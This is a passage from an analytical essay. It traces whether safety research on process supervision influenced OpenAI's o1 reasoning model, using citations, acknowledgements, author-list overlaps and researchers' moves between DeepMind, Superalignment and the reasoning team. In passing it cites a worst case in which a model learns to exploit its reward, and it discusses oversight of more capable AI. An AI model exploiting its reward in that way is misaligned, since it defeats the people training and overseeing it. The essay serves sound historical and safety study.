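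Safety also affected what they measured. They reported bad steps separately from wrong answers because, "from a safety perspective", they cared about errors that an easy check would miss. To find these errors, they paid trained raters to read solutions whose answers were already known to be right. A team that only wanted a higher score on GSM8K would have had little reason to pay for this.

Lightman and colleagues begin with reliability. A single mistake can ruin a long solution, so they want reward models that catch mistakes. They then say that step labels show exactly where an error is, and only after that do they list advantages for alignment. Their discussion follows the same order, first attributing the strong results to more precise feedback and then covering alignment in a separate part. There they cite Ought for its argument against using outcomes as a proxy and, in the same paragraph,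 Cotra's essay for the worst case, in which a model learns to exploit the reward.

Unlike the DeepMind team, they did not report how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning steps, and every headline result is a share of correct final answers. This choice fits two explanations about equally well. They may have cared about safety and judged performance by outcomes to persuade colleagues who cared about scores, which was Ought's own theory of how research taste might change. Or they may have wanted better scores and noticed that their method also had safety advantages.

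The citations help a little in choosing between these accounts. Cotra's essay appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI safety, and a team with no interest in the subject probably wouldn't have known it. So somebody on the team read safety writing and took it seriously enough to cite it. The citation doesn't show whether that person helped start the project, because the paper would look much the same if they had joined halfway through.

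OpenAI's own earlier work also led towards this study. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K and trained outcome reward models on it, and Cobbe is the corresponding author of the 2023 paper. The DeepMind team took its problems and its recipe for outcome reward models from Cobbe's work. Someone who had spent two years improving reward models for mathematics could well have moved from scoring whole solutions to scoring steps for purely technical reasons. Safety researchers may still have made this change happen sooner, or been the reason the team chose human labels over automatic ones.

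DeepMind's influence is much clearer. Lightman and colleagues say they followed a similar methodology, list the differences, and try to explain why DeepMind had found no advantage in final answers from process supervision. They attribute that result to scale, arguing that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that the advantage appears with more step labels.

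They wrote that process supervision had reached similar results with less data, while the earlier DeepMind study's own abstract gives that advantage to outcome supervision. Both summaries are defensible. Training on final answers took less human writing than training on full solutions. But DeepMind's process reward model learned from labels on 1,560 solutions, while its outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or some 680,000. (DeepMind built the process model from the outcome model, which gave it a head start.) People who cite a paper as a courtesy don't usually get into this kind of detail.

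### What papers on reasoning models cite them for

OpenAI announced o1 itself in a web post, without the review of earlier research that a scientific paper would have. The lack of a citation is almost no evidence of influence either way, because OpenAI did not describe its training method in enough detail for anyone to expect one.

DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Lightman's paper in at least four places, for different purposes. One citation is for a set of test problems. Lightman's team had moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into its training data, and other developers now use the remaining 500 as a benchmark called MATH-500. DeepSeek would have included a citation like this even if nobody there had any interest in supervising steps.

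In a review of earlier research, DeepSeek's team cites both Lightman and Uesato for process reward models as one way to choose the best of several answers. It then cites Lightman among methods that reward the soundness of the reasoning, and says that "unlike these methods" DeepSeek rewards outcomes. The fourth citation, again with Uesato, is under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". The team calls process reward models a reasonable method but reports that their benefits were limited compared with the extra computation they required in its experiments. It adds that its failures do not rule out building good reasoning models with such methods.

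A citation under "Unsuccessful Attempts" is evidence against the claim that safety researchers supplied the method behind DeepSeek-R1. But it is better evidence than a background citation that the earlier research affected what DeepSeek's researchers did, because trying a method takes time and computing power. DeepSeek's researchers also had experience with process reward models before they chose to reward outcomes instead. Peiyi Wang, who had led a 2023 paper on process reward models, was one of two people whom *DeepSeek-R1* credits with showing that rewards for outcomes were enough to produce long chains of thought.

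DeepSeek's choice was also close to what DeepMind had recommended. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback tends to suit tasks whose results can be checked reliably and completely, and that process feedback suits the rest. DeepSeek used automatic checks for mathematics and code. Someone who counted only whether a company adopted process supervision would miss that the DeepMind paper also recommends outcome feedback for some tasks.

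Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, cite Lightman for the MATH-500 problems. They mention that their method does without process reward models, but give no reference for them. Their citation of McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI may be more relevant to safety research. They cite that work to support their use of a reward model that reasons in writing before it gives a score. McAleese and colleagues had a safety purpose: they trained language models to criticise other models' output so that people could supervise it better. The citation is still far from showing that the Kimi team got the idea there.

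The two step-supervision papers have become the standard references for process reward models. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, cite both when they define the term. The term's meaning has since shifted, however. To avoid the cost of human labels, many later researchers label steps automatically. They have a model continue from a given step a set number of times, and count the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right final answer.

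Automatic labels depend on outcomes. A step can get a good label because it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not anyone would find it sound, and this gives up most of what Ought wanted from supervising process. Uesato and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a person rating intermediate steps might really be rating their results. Researchers who use automatic labels are right to cite the 2022 and 2023 papers, where they got the format, but a reader who follows the citations back could conclude that the safety argument spread with the format.

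### How often a citation means influence

Surveys of scientists suggest that many citations reflect little influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of the references in their papers. Respondents reported that 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. Citations of the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence.

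Economists have a similar problem when they use patent citations to trace how knowledge spreads. Patent examiners can add citations to an application, so the inventor may never have heard of a patent it cites. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents.

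Research papers have a milder version of this, because reviewers often ask for more references. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions a review process, and an outsider cannot tell which references the team would have included without being asked. The earliest public version of a paper is therefore the better one to check.

The survey result also shows how quickly a chain of citations weakens as evidence. If each citation has a 46% chance of reflecting real influence, and the links are independent, the chance that influence runs through a three-link chain is only about 10% (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10). That is a reasonable starting estimate for someone who has seen only the reference lists, but reading the papers changes it a great deal. The link from DeepMind's study to OpenAI's is close to certain because the two share so much of their method. Ought and DeepMind influenced each other.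 The most important link, from OpenAI's study to o1, isn't a citation.

Reference lists can also omit influences. Once an idea is familiar, people cite a recent technical paper for it, or nothing. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. When DeepSeek's researchers discuss process reward models, they cite the DeepMind and OpenAI papers but not the essay that both papers cite. An engineer who heard the case for readable steps from a colleague would have nothing to put in a reference list. Citation counts therefore tend to understate the influence of essays and conversations, and to overstate the influence of work that includes a benchmark.

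### What acknowledgements add

A citation shows the authors knew of a text by the time they published, while an acknowledgement shows they had contact with a person. Lightman and colleagues thank nine people for feedback and discussions, including Uesato and Francis Song, who co-wrote the DeepMind study. The OpenAI team could therefore have learned things from DeepMind's researchers that were never in the paper, such as which experiments had failed and what those researchers would do differently.

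Acknowledgements rarely show when the contact took place or what it was about. People who commented on a finished draft are thanked in the same way as people who gave advice at the start of a project. OpenAI's list also includes Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the MATH dataset and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The discussions could therefore have been about test problems, safety, or both.

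The methods sometimes contain hints about when two teams talked. DeepMind's researchers at first asked their labellers to write a corrected version of each mistaken step, but found the task too hard to explain, as they reported in an appendix. In its first phase of data collection, OpenAI also let labellers write their own steps when all the model's suggestions were bad, but dropped the practice because solutions often got stuck. Both teams eventually asked people to find the first mistake and stop there. If OpenAI's team had talked to Uesato before it began, it might have avoided the first phase, which suggests that the project was already under way when they spoke. This is weak evidence, since the two tasks were not identical and teams often repeat each other's mistakes.

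The OpenAI team does not thank Stuhlmüller, Byun, Christiano or Cotra in its acknowledgements. Its members may have read the essays on their own, or heard of them from Uesato or from safety researchers at OpenAI, but the paper records no direct contact with the people who wrote them. The DeepMind paper has no acknowledgements, and the contact between Uesato and Ought is on record only because Ought mentioned it. Anyone tracing this kind of influence should therefore check documents from both groups.

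In their acknowledgements, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI thank Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, "for encouraging us to scale up data collection". The labels were probably expensive, so this is evidence for the claim about resources: a senior person was pushing for more spending on step supervision more than a year before o1. They don't explain why he encouraged it. Zaremba may have found the alignment argument convincing, or he may have seen that accuracy kept rising with more labels.

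Uesato appears at every stage of the chain, so the citations and acknowledgements connecting the three documents are far from independent, and several might not exist without Uesato's interest in the subject. They are good evidence that a safety researcher helped carry the idea of step supervision between organisations. An interview with Uesato and Cobbe about when they began to talk would be more useful for finding out who first wanted it at OpenAI than a longer search of reference lists.

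## Comparing author lists

The names of the people who worked on o1 and on OpenAI's study of step supervision are public, although no reference list connects the two. OpenAI's credits for o1 name 236 people. The research part lists 21 "foundational contributors", seven leaders, 47 core contributors and 93 contributors, along with programme managers and executives. The safety part lists 70 people, 17 of whom also appear in the research part. OpenAI does not define these headings or describe what anyone did, and the names under each heading are in alphabetical order, so their order does not show who contributed more.

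### Counting the names

*Let's Verify Step by Step* has ten authors. The table below lists them and the headings under which OpenAI credits them for o1. The last column gives their headings for GPT-4o, taken from the credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI released GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in the same year as o1. An asterisk marks a primary author.

| Author | o1 credits | GPT-4o credits |
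|---|---|---|
| Hunter Lightman* | Foundational contributor | None |
| Vineet Kosaraju* | Foundational contributor | None |
| Yura Burda* | None | None |
| Harri Edwards | None | None |
| Bowen Baker | Contributor; internal red teaming | None |
| Teddy Lee | None | None |
| Jan Leike | None | Additional leadership |
| John Schulman | None | Post-training organization lead; additional leadership |
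| Ilya Sutskever | Foundational contributor | Additional leadership |
| Karl Cobbe* | Foundational contributor | None |

The step-supervision paper has ten authors. Five are in the o1 credits, four of them as foundational contributors. Three are in the GPT-4o credits, and all three held senior posts. Three of the paper's four primary authors were central to o1, but OpenAI does not credit any of them for GPT-4o. The connection between the paper and o1 is therefore more than a shared employer.

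Lightman and colleagues thank 15 people by name, and 11 of them are in the o1 credits. Four are foundational contributors: Jonathan Gordon and Francis Song, who gave feedback, and Giambattista Parascandolo and Daniel Selsam, who helped build a collection of mathematical text for training. Mark Chen, Lukasz Kaiser and Wojciech Zaremba are among o1's seven research leaders. Oleg Murk is a core contributor, Ben Sokolowsky and Jonathan Ward are contributors, and Jonathan Uesato is listed under safety. Joshua Achiam, Dan Hendrycks, Peter Hoeschele and Aris Kostantinidis are not in the credits.

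Eleven out of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the same 15 people are also in the GPT-4o credits. The four foundational contributors are better evidence, because none of them is in the GPT-4o credits. Counting the four authors as well, eight of o1's 21 foundational contributors wrote the 2023 paper or helped with it.

The DeepMind study has a weaker connection to o1. Only two of the nine people who wrote it, Song and Uesato, are in the o1 credits. OpenAI lists Song as a foundational contributor and Uesato only under "Preparedness Evaluations", which test whether a model could help cause severe harm.

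### Papers without a safety programme

These counts would support a claim about safety researchers only if papers with no safety purpose had clearly lower counts. The best paper for comparison is Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, OpenAI's earlier study of outcome reward models. Its stated aims were to diagnose why language models failed at mathematics and to help other researchers improve them.

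"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" has 12 authors, seven of whom are in the o1 credits. Cobbe and Kosaraju are listed as foundational contributors, Mohammad Bavarian as a contributor, and Christopher Hesse under "Supporting Leadership". Chen, Kaiser and Jerry Tworek are research leaders, and Tworek led the whole project. Heewoo Jun, Matthias Plappert, Jacob Hilton, Reiichiro Nakano and Schulman are not in the credits. The paper has no safety programme and was published nearly three years before o1, yet its overlap with the credits is slightly higher than that of the step-supervision paper.

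Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman are authors on both papers. Of the other authors, five of nine on the 2021 paper worked on o1, compared with three of seven on the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper names more of o1's foundational contributors, eight compared with three, counting both authors and people thanked. But it was published much closer to o1, and some of the eight may not have been at OpenAI in 2021. Lightman, for example, joined in about early 2022.

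The DeepMind study needs a different comparison, because anyone who worked on both it and o1 had to change employers. At Google, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models solve more problems when the examples in their prompt include worked steps. They were mainly interested in performance, although they mention that the steps give a partial view of how a model reached its answer. One of the nine authors, Jason Wei, is credited on o1 as a foundational contributor. The DeepMind study also has nine authors, and two are credited on o1, one as a foundational contributor and Uesato for safety testing, but a difference of one person is far too small to mean anything.

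The simplest explanation for all this is that one group of people at OpenAI kept working on mathematics. In the 2023 talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman described being on a team called MathGen that was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems, and presented the 2021 paper as an early part of that work. The team continued after o1. Alexander Wei, one of o1's core contributors, mentions being on MathGen in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, an interview about a later model.

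The team's methods also developed gradually. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they treated this as a source of wrong labels, with no reference to safety. Their reward model gave a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of once at the end. They suspected that this led it to evaluate the reasoning throughout a solution. The model still learned only from final answers, but going from there to scoring each step was a fairly small change.

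Overlap between the author lists is almost useless for choosing between two explanations. One is that the mathematics team went from verifiers to step labels to o1 for its own technical reasons. The other is that safety researchers persuaded the team to try step labels, which later helped to produce o1. We would expect to see many of the same names under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

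The overlap is evidence against a third explanation, that a separate group built o1 without knowing much about step supervision. Several of the researchers who had collected the step labels, and so knew what the labels could do, had central roles in the project. The overlap doesn't show whether they used the labels.

### Which of them were safety researchers

We have to know who was a safety researcher when the step-supervision paper came out in May 2023. Its four foundational contributors are poor candidates. Lightman's job was to improve reasoning. Cobbe and Kosaraju had been working on reward models for mathematics since at least 2021. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, responsible for much more than safety, although two months later he began co-leading a new safety group called Superalignment. The count is one out of four if he is considered a safety researcher in May 2023, and zero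 otherwise.

Baker, the fifth author in the o1 credits, is harder to classify. In December 2023 Baker was a primary author of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a Superalignment paper about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Baker may have been working on safety in May or moved to it afterwards. OpenAI credits Baker for o1 both as a research contributor and for internal red teaming, in which employees try to make a model misbehave.

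Leike is the author who was most clearly a safety researcher, since he led OpenAI's alignment work, but he is not in the o1 credits. He had left the company by then, but OpenAI credited Sutskever, who had also left. Leike's absence is therefore some evidence that he had no large part in building o1. We can infer little from it about whether he had influenced the people who did, because companies don't normally credit someone for persuading colleagues two years earlier.

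Among the people thanked, Uesato had published on AI safety before helping with either step-supervision paper. The o1 credits connect Uesato with testing the model, not training it. Song is more relevant to the claim about method, having co-written a study that was partly about safety, advised OpenAI's team on its own version, and become a foundational contributor to o1. But nothing in these lists shows that safety was Song's main concern, and a specialist in training language models could have followed the same path. OpenAI has introduced Parascandolo, who is thanked in both of its mathematics papers, as the leader of a research team focused on reinforcement learning.

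As a check, the comparison can also start from papers by declared safety teams. One is the Superalignment paper that Baker worked on. Another Superalignment paper, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, came out two months before o1. The table compares them with the other four papers.

| Paper | Employer | Authors | In o1 credits | Foundational contributors | Research leaders |
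|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | OpenAI | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Google | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kirchner and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each OpenAI paper shares between a third and three-fifths of its authors with the o1 credits, whatever its subject. The papers differ in the last two columns. Sutskever is the only foundational contributor from either Superalignment paper. Without him, the step-supervision paper still has three foundational contributors, and the 2021 paper has two, along with three leaders. The foundational contributors and leaders of o1 overlap much more with OpenAI's mathematics research than with its safety research.

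Still, some people from the safety teams did work on o1. Baker, Pavel Izmailov, Yining Chen and Manas Joglekar are listed as contributors to its research, and Nat McAleese as a core contributor. This is fairly good evidence that people with a background in safety did part of the work on o1, but not that they started the project or changed its direction. OpenAI listed 168 people under the four main research headings, and the credits don't show whether these five worked on training, on making the reasoning legible, or on something unrelated to safety.

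### Mistakes that change the count

With lists this short, one or two wrong matches can change the conclusion. Searching the o1 credits by surname turns up six of the 2023 paper's ten authors, but one of those matches is Reimar Leike, not Jan Leike. The GPT-4o credits list both, with Reimar as lead for the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, and Jan among the leadership.

The same shortcut raises the DeepMind count from two to four, by matching Ramana Kumar with Ananya Kumar and Lisa Wang with any of six other Wangs. It raises the Google paper's count from one to three, by matching Xuezhi Wang with those same six Wangs and Denny Zhou with Wenda Zhou.

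Searching for exact full names causes the opposite problem. The 2023 acknowledgements list Ben Sokolowsky and Mohammad Bavarian, who appear in the o1 credits as Benjamin and Mo. Burda's first name is Yura in one paper and Yuri in another. Bibliographies are worse, because they often give only initials and cut long lists short. The 2023 paper's bibliography lists one WebGPT author as "S. Jain", who could be Saachi Jain or Shantanu Jain, both of whom OpenAI credits for GPT-4o. Its entry for the 2021 verifier paper stops after ten names, which leaves out Hesse and Schulman and gives an overlap of six in ten instead of seven in twelve. Copying names from the papers themselves and checking each match by hand is safer.

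Senior people need separate treatment because a company may list an executive for having the original idea, advising the team every week, or approving its budget. Burns and colleagues mark ten of their 12 authors as primary, all except Leike and Sutskever, the heads of the group. It makes sense to repeat the count without such names when assessing the claim about method. But senior people may be the most important names on the list for the claim about resources, because they could decide what OpenAI paid for. Sutskever's name on both the 2023 paper and the o1 credits shows that someone with that power knew about step supervision, but not what he thought of the safety argument.

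Seventeen people appear in both parts of the o1 credits, so adding up the headings counts them twice, or three times in Mia Glaese's case, and gives 256 entries for 236 people. The overlap can also make it look as if many safety researchers built the model. Zaremba, for example, is listed both as a research leader and under internal red teaming, and Eric Wallace is both a core contributor and a safety lead. A safety credit shows that someone worked on the safety of o1, perhaps when the model was nearly finished, but not what their job was in 2022 or 2023, when any advocacy would have had to take effect.

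Departures probably reduced the overlap. In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues noted that Burda, Edwards and Leike did their work "while at OpenAI", so at least three of the five authors missing from the o1 credits had already left. If they had stayed and joined the project, the overlap could have been eight in ten. If safety researchers were also more likely to leave than their colleagues, the o1 credits would understate how much safety researchers contributed to the earlier work.

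## Tracing people who changed teams

Author lists do not show when someone joined a project or what they contributed, and for o1 the timing matters a great deal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up reasoning models. OpenAI must have begun funding the research before then. A safety researcher who joined the reasoning work in 2024 could have affected o1's design, but cannot have caused a decision that OpenAI made in 2023 or earlier.

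What the person brought to the new team also matters. Someone might bring a method, such as training on step labels, or a value, such as wanting people to be able to check a model's work. Many would bring only a general skill, such as running reinforcement learning on very large models. Companies hire people for that skill whatever they think about safety, so the move of someone who brought nothing else is no evidence that safety arguments had any effect.

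### Putting a date on a move

Papers are the most common record. They name an employer, but the work may have been done months before publication. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as the work of OpenAI's "superalignment scalable oversight team", although OpenAI had already closed the Superalignment group when the paper came out. Jan Leike had left OpenAI too, so a footnote to his name marks the work as done while he was there. The paper shows where six people worked at some point before the summer of 2024, but little about where they worked that summer.

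Personal pages better describe what someone did, but they seldom give months, and people rewrite them. Izmailov's page, *Pavel Izmailov*, once listed work on o1, work on the Superalignment team, and the names of the three people who led that work. By early 2026, Izmailov had cut this to a single phrase about reasoning and "superintelligent AI alignment" at OpenAI. Anyone who relies on a page like this should save a dated copy or look for older versions in a web archive.

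Companies also publish staff credits, which are good evidence that someone had joined by a certain date. A missing name is much weaker evidence that someone had not. The long list in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) omits Hunter Lightman, who had been at OpenAI for about a year, and Karl Cobbe, who had been publishing there since at least 2021. Common surnames cause confusion here too. The only Song in the GPT-4 credits is Yang Song, who is not the Francis Song of the DeepMind study.

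Two records together can narrow down when someone changed teams. Jason Wei, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, reports working at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023. OpenAI credited Wei for work on GPT-4, so the move must have happened between January and March 2023, before the mid-2023 results. But Wei dates the work on o1 to 2024. Someone can join a project a year after joining the company, and usually only the date of joining the company becomes public.

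Labels can also mislead. OpenAI listed Wei under "model safety" for GPT-4, so anyone who sorted people by heading alone would count Wei as a safety researcher who moved to the reasoning team. But Wei describes the years at Google as work on getting more out of language models.

### Song and Uesato

Francis Song and Jonathan Uesato both helped write DeepMind's 2022 study of step supervision, and both later worked on o1. OpenAI credits Song for the reasoning research and Uesato only for safety testing, even though Uesato's background makes him seem more likely to have brought the safety case to OpenAI. He was a lead author of the study, had done earlier work on AI safety, and had a link to Ought.

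Neither move has a firm date. The study lists both at DeepMind in November 2022, and the credits list both at OpenAI by the release of o1, 22 months later. If Song was equally likely to have moved in any of those months, the chance of a move before July 2023 is about one in three. OpenAI's word "foundational" suggests early work and should raise that figure, though the company never defines the term.

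The acknowledgements in OpenAI's own study of step supervision, from May 2023, point slightly the other way. Lightman and colleagues thank nine people for feedback and discussions without giving their employers. Six of them are in the GPT-4 credits from two months earlier. The other three are Song, Uesato and Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks never worked on GPT-4 and ran an outside organisation. So Song and Uesato may still have been outsiders that spring, or they may have been recent arrivals or employees who, like Lightman, are not in the GPT-4 credits.

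Even if Song did arrive in time, we still need to ask what expertise Song brought. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, March 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a source. The paper credits Song with infrastructure for reinforcement learning. OpenAI would have wanted that skill for a reasoning project even if nobody there had read anything about process supervision.

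Song also knew the results of the DeepMind study from working on it, and they did not clearly favour supervising steps. Uesato and colleagues had found that training on final answers gave about the same accuracy with much less human labelling. By passing this on, Song could have encouraged OpenAI to reward outcomes, the opposite of what Ought wanted. Song's move is therefore decent evidence that someone on OpenAI's project understood both methods, but almost no evidence about which one Song recommended.

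Uesato seems to have kept an interest in safety after changing employers, since the work at OpenAI was safety testing. The record is better evidence of that than of Uesato bringing a training method to OpenAI. Uesato knew more about step supervision than almost anyone and could have advised the people training o1 while working as a tester, but no public evidence connects that knowledge with a decision about the model. Start dates for both researchers, and a sentence from each on what they were hired to do, would be more useful than all the evidence above.

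### A wider group from DeepMind

Others made the same move as Song and Uesato. Eleven people wrote the GopherCite paper, and four of them are in the o1 credits: Song, Nat McAleese, Maja Trebacz and Mia Glaese. A fifth, Jacob Menick, was at OpenAI in time to work on GPT-4. According to the computer science bibliography dblp, Glaese, McAleese, Trebacz and Uesato co-wrote another 2022 DeepMind paper, on the alignment of dialogue agents.

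This makes Song's move less informative about step supervision. GopherCite has nothing to do with labelling steps, yet four of its 11 authors ended up on o1, compared with two of nine for the step-supervision study. People from one circle at DeepMind were going to OpenAI, probably in part because former colleagues already worked there, so their moves are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

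However, the circle did share the value of making a model's answers easy to check. Menick and colleagues wanted a person to be able to check an answer without redoing the research, and quotations reduced the effort for the people who rated the model's answers. The case for readable reasoning is similar. They also cautioned that a supporting quotation might not reflect the model's actual reason for making a claim, a doubt that people later raised about chains of thought. If safety-minded researchers influenced the design of o1 through their presence on the team, this group is a good place to look for evidence of it.

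Some of the general technique had first passed from OpenAI to DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the GopherCite paper and the step-supervision study, had earlier worked at OpenAI and helped write a 2019 paper there on tuning language models with human preferences. Both DeepMind teams built on that paper. Leike moved the other way, from DeepMind, where he had prototyped learning from human feedback, to OpenAI. By 2022 the two companies had exchanged so many people and papers that it is hard to credit any part of the reinforcement learning method to only one of them.

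### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run many more alignment studies. Jan Leike said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the deadline was the middle of 2027 (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

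The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, announced their departures within hours of each other (Fortune, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member, had already gone, reportedly fired for leaking information. OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to a CNBC report that Longterm Wiki summarises, and Leike publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. A week after the resignations, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept its promise of computing power for the team.

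Two of the team's papers show where some of its members went next. Burns and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023, and McAleese and colleagues published their paper on critics about six months later. Together the papers have 16 authors besides Sutskever, and six of them are in the o1 credits.

| Person | Superalignment paper | Heading in the o1 credits | Further evidence of work on reasoning |
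|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel Izmailov | Burns and colleagues | Contributor | Personal page confirms work on reasoning and o1 |
| Yining Chen | Burns and colleagues | Contributor | None found |
| Manas Joglekar | Burns and colleagues | Contributor; safety research | None found |
| Bowen Baker | Burns and colleagues | Contributor; internal red teaming | Co-author of the step-supervision paper |
| Nat McAleese | McAleese and colleagues | Core contributor | Data and evaluation for a later programming model |
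| Maja Trebacz | McAleese and colleagues | Contributor | None found |

The dates nearly settle the claim about investment, because OpenAI founded the Superalignment team at about the time of the first convincing results on reasoning. A member who helped start the reasoning work would have had to do so before joining the team. The record leaves that possibility open only for Baker, who had co-authored the step-supervision paper by May 2023. That paper shows an interest in reasoning before the team existed, but not that the interest came from concern about safety.

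Joining Superalignment also did not necessarily make someone a long-term safety researcher. OpenAI recruited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them that this was the "time to make the switch". It also took staff from other teams, such as Adrien Ecoffet, a primary author of the weak-to-strong paper, who had worked on optimisation and architecture for GPT-4. Izmailov finished a doctorate in 2023, after internships at Amazon and Google, and within about a year and a half had worked on both Superalignment and o1. Izmailov's page does not give the order, but the publication dates suggest that Superalignment came first. If so, one could describe Izmailov either as a safety researcher who moved to reasoning or as a machine learning researcher who spent some months on safety.

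### What they could have carried

Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. Since no model is yet much smarter than people at everything, they used a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. To see how well the large model could have done, they also trained an identical one on correct labels.

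Their main measure was the share of the gap that the large model closed. For example, if the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, then training on the small model's labels has closed half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Changing the training objective to reward the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the smaller model's labels, raised the share to nearly 80%.

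This method seems to have little use in training a model like o1 on mathematics, because mathematics problems come with answer keys and so the supervision isn't weak. It could help a reward model judge work that nobody can check, but Burns and colleagues got some of their poorest results in reward modelling. They also distinguish step supervision from their own work, citing Lightman's paper as an example of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise models better. They were studying what to do when the supervision stays poor.

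McAleese and colleagues worked on scalable oversight, and their method is closer to reasoning. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. A model then wrote several critiques of the code, and contractors rated them. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic model with reinforcement learning. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the trained model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to find as many of the inserted bugs.

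A team building a reasoning model could use a critic like this to judge steps, or to teach a model to find its own mistakes. But the critic was designed for open-ended tasks that have no answer key, and the only detailed record of McAleese's work on reasoning concerns a task that has one. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI credits McAleese with data preparation and evaluation for a version of o1 that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest where a computer can test each solution. Months of collecting difficult code examples would have been good practice for that job. The record suggests that McAleese brought a useful skill to the reasoning work, but it doesn't mention the critic.

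Methods can also spread between teams without anyone changing teams. Before their experiments, Lightman and colleagues trained their models further on a collection of mathematical text that included about 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data", a term they don't explain. McAleese and colleagues describe their critic models as a continuation of research from 2022 on models that criticise answers, some of it from OpenAI's alignment team. The critiques grading data may have come from that research. If so, material from safety work was already part of the mathematics project before the Superalignment team existed, and tracing people who changed teams wouldn't reveal it.

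Ordinary job moves are a simpler explanation for why six former Superalignment authors worked on o1. When a company closes a team, those who stay need other work, so some of the six may have joined the reasoning project because it had room for them. Others may have moved before May 2024 because the work was exciting. We would expect to find several of them in the credits even if nobody on the project wanted their ideas about safety, so the six names barely change how likely the claim about method is to be true.

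The careers of Baker and Joglekar are better evidence that safety researchers influenced o1's design than that they influenced the decision to build it. Both are credited under a research heading and a safety heading, so at least two people from the Superalignment team worked on o1's safety while also contributing to the research. The dates make it unlikely that Joglekar's work on the Superalignment team affected OpenAI's decision to build a reasoning model, though Baker may have had a say in that decision before joining the team. Either of them could have influenced how the model's reasoning would be used and monitored. A stronger conclusion would require a colleague to attribute a particular decision about o1 to one of them.

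### Sutskever

Sutskever is a separate case because he was a leader of both efforts. He was still OpenAI's chief scientist when the company announced that he had made superalignment his "core research focus", and it credited him for o1 four months after he left.

Sutskever publicly moved from directing all of OpenAI's research to leading a safety team. Comparing only the Superalignment papers with the o1 credits would wrongly suggest that he was a safety researcher who moved to reasoning. He was most likely acting as chief scientist in whatever he did to get reasoning research started. He may well have had safety in mind at the time, but we can't tell that from his job titles.

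The reasoning results may even have encouraged OpenAI's leaders to take safety more seriously. Pachocki recalls spending the night after those results at the office with a colleague, Szymon Sidor, thinking about machines that would be smarter than people and how to alert others. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team at around the same time. The connection is only a guess based on timing, because the announcement does not mention any new results and the leaders had probably been planning the team for a while. Still, it is a reason not to assume that influence between the two groups ran from safety to reasoning.

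### Moves toward safety, and moves since o1

Other senior people have moved from building models to working on safety. John Schulman, who co-wrote both of OpenAI's papers on checking mathematical solutions, co-led the team that developed models for ChatGPT from 2022 to 2024. According to a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he then went to Anthropic to work on alignment, and his interests include scalable oversight. A move like his brings knowledge of how to build the models to the safety team.

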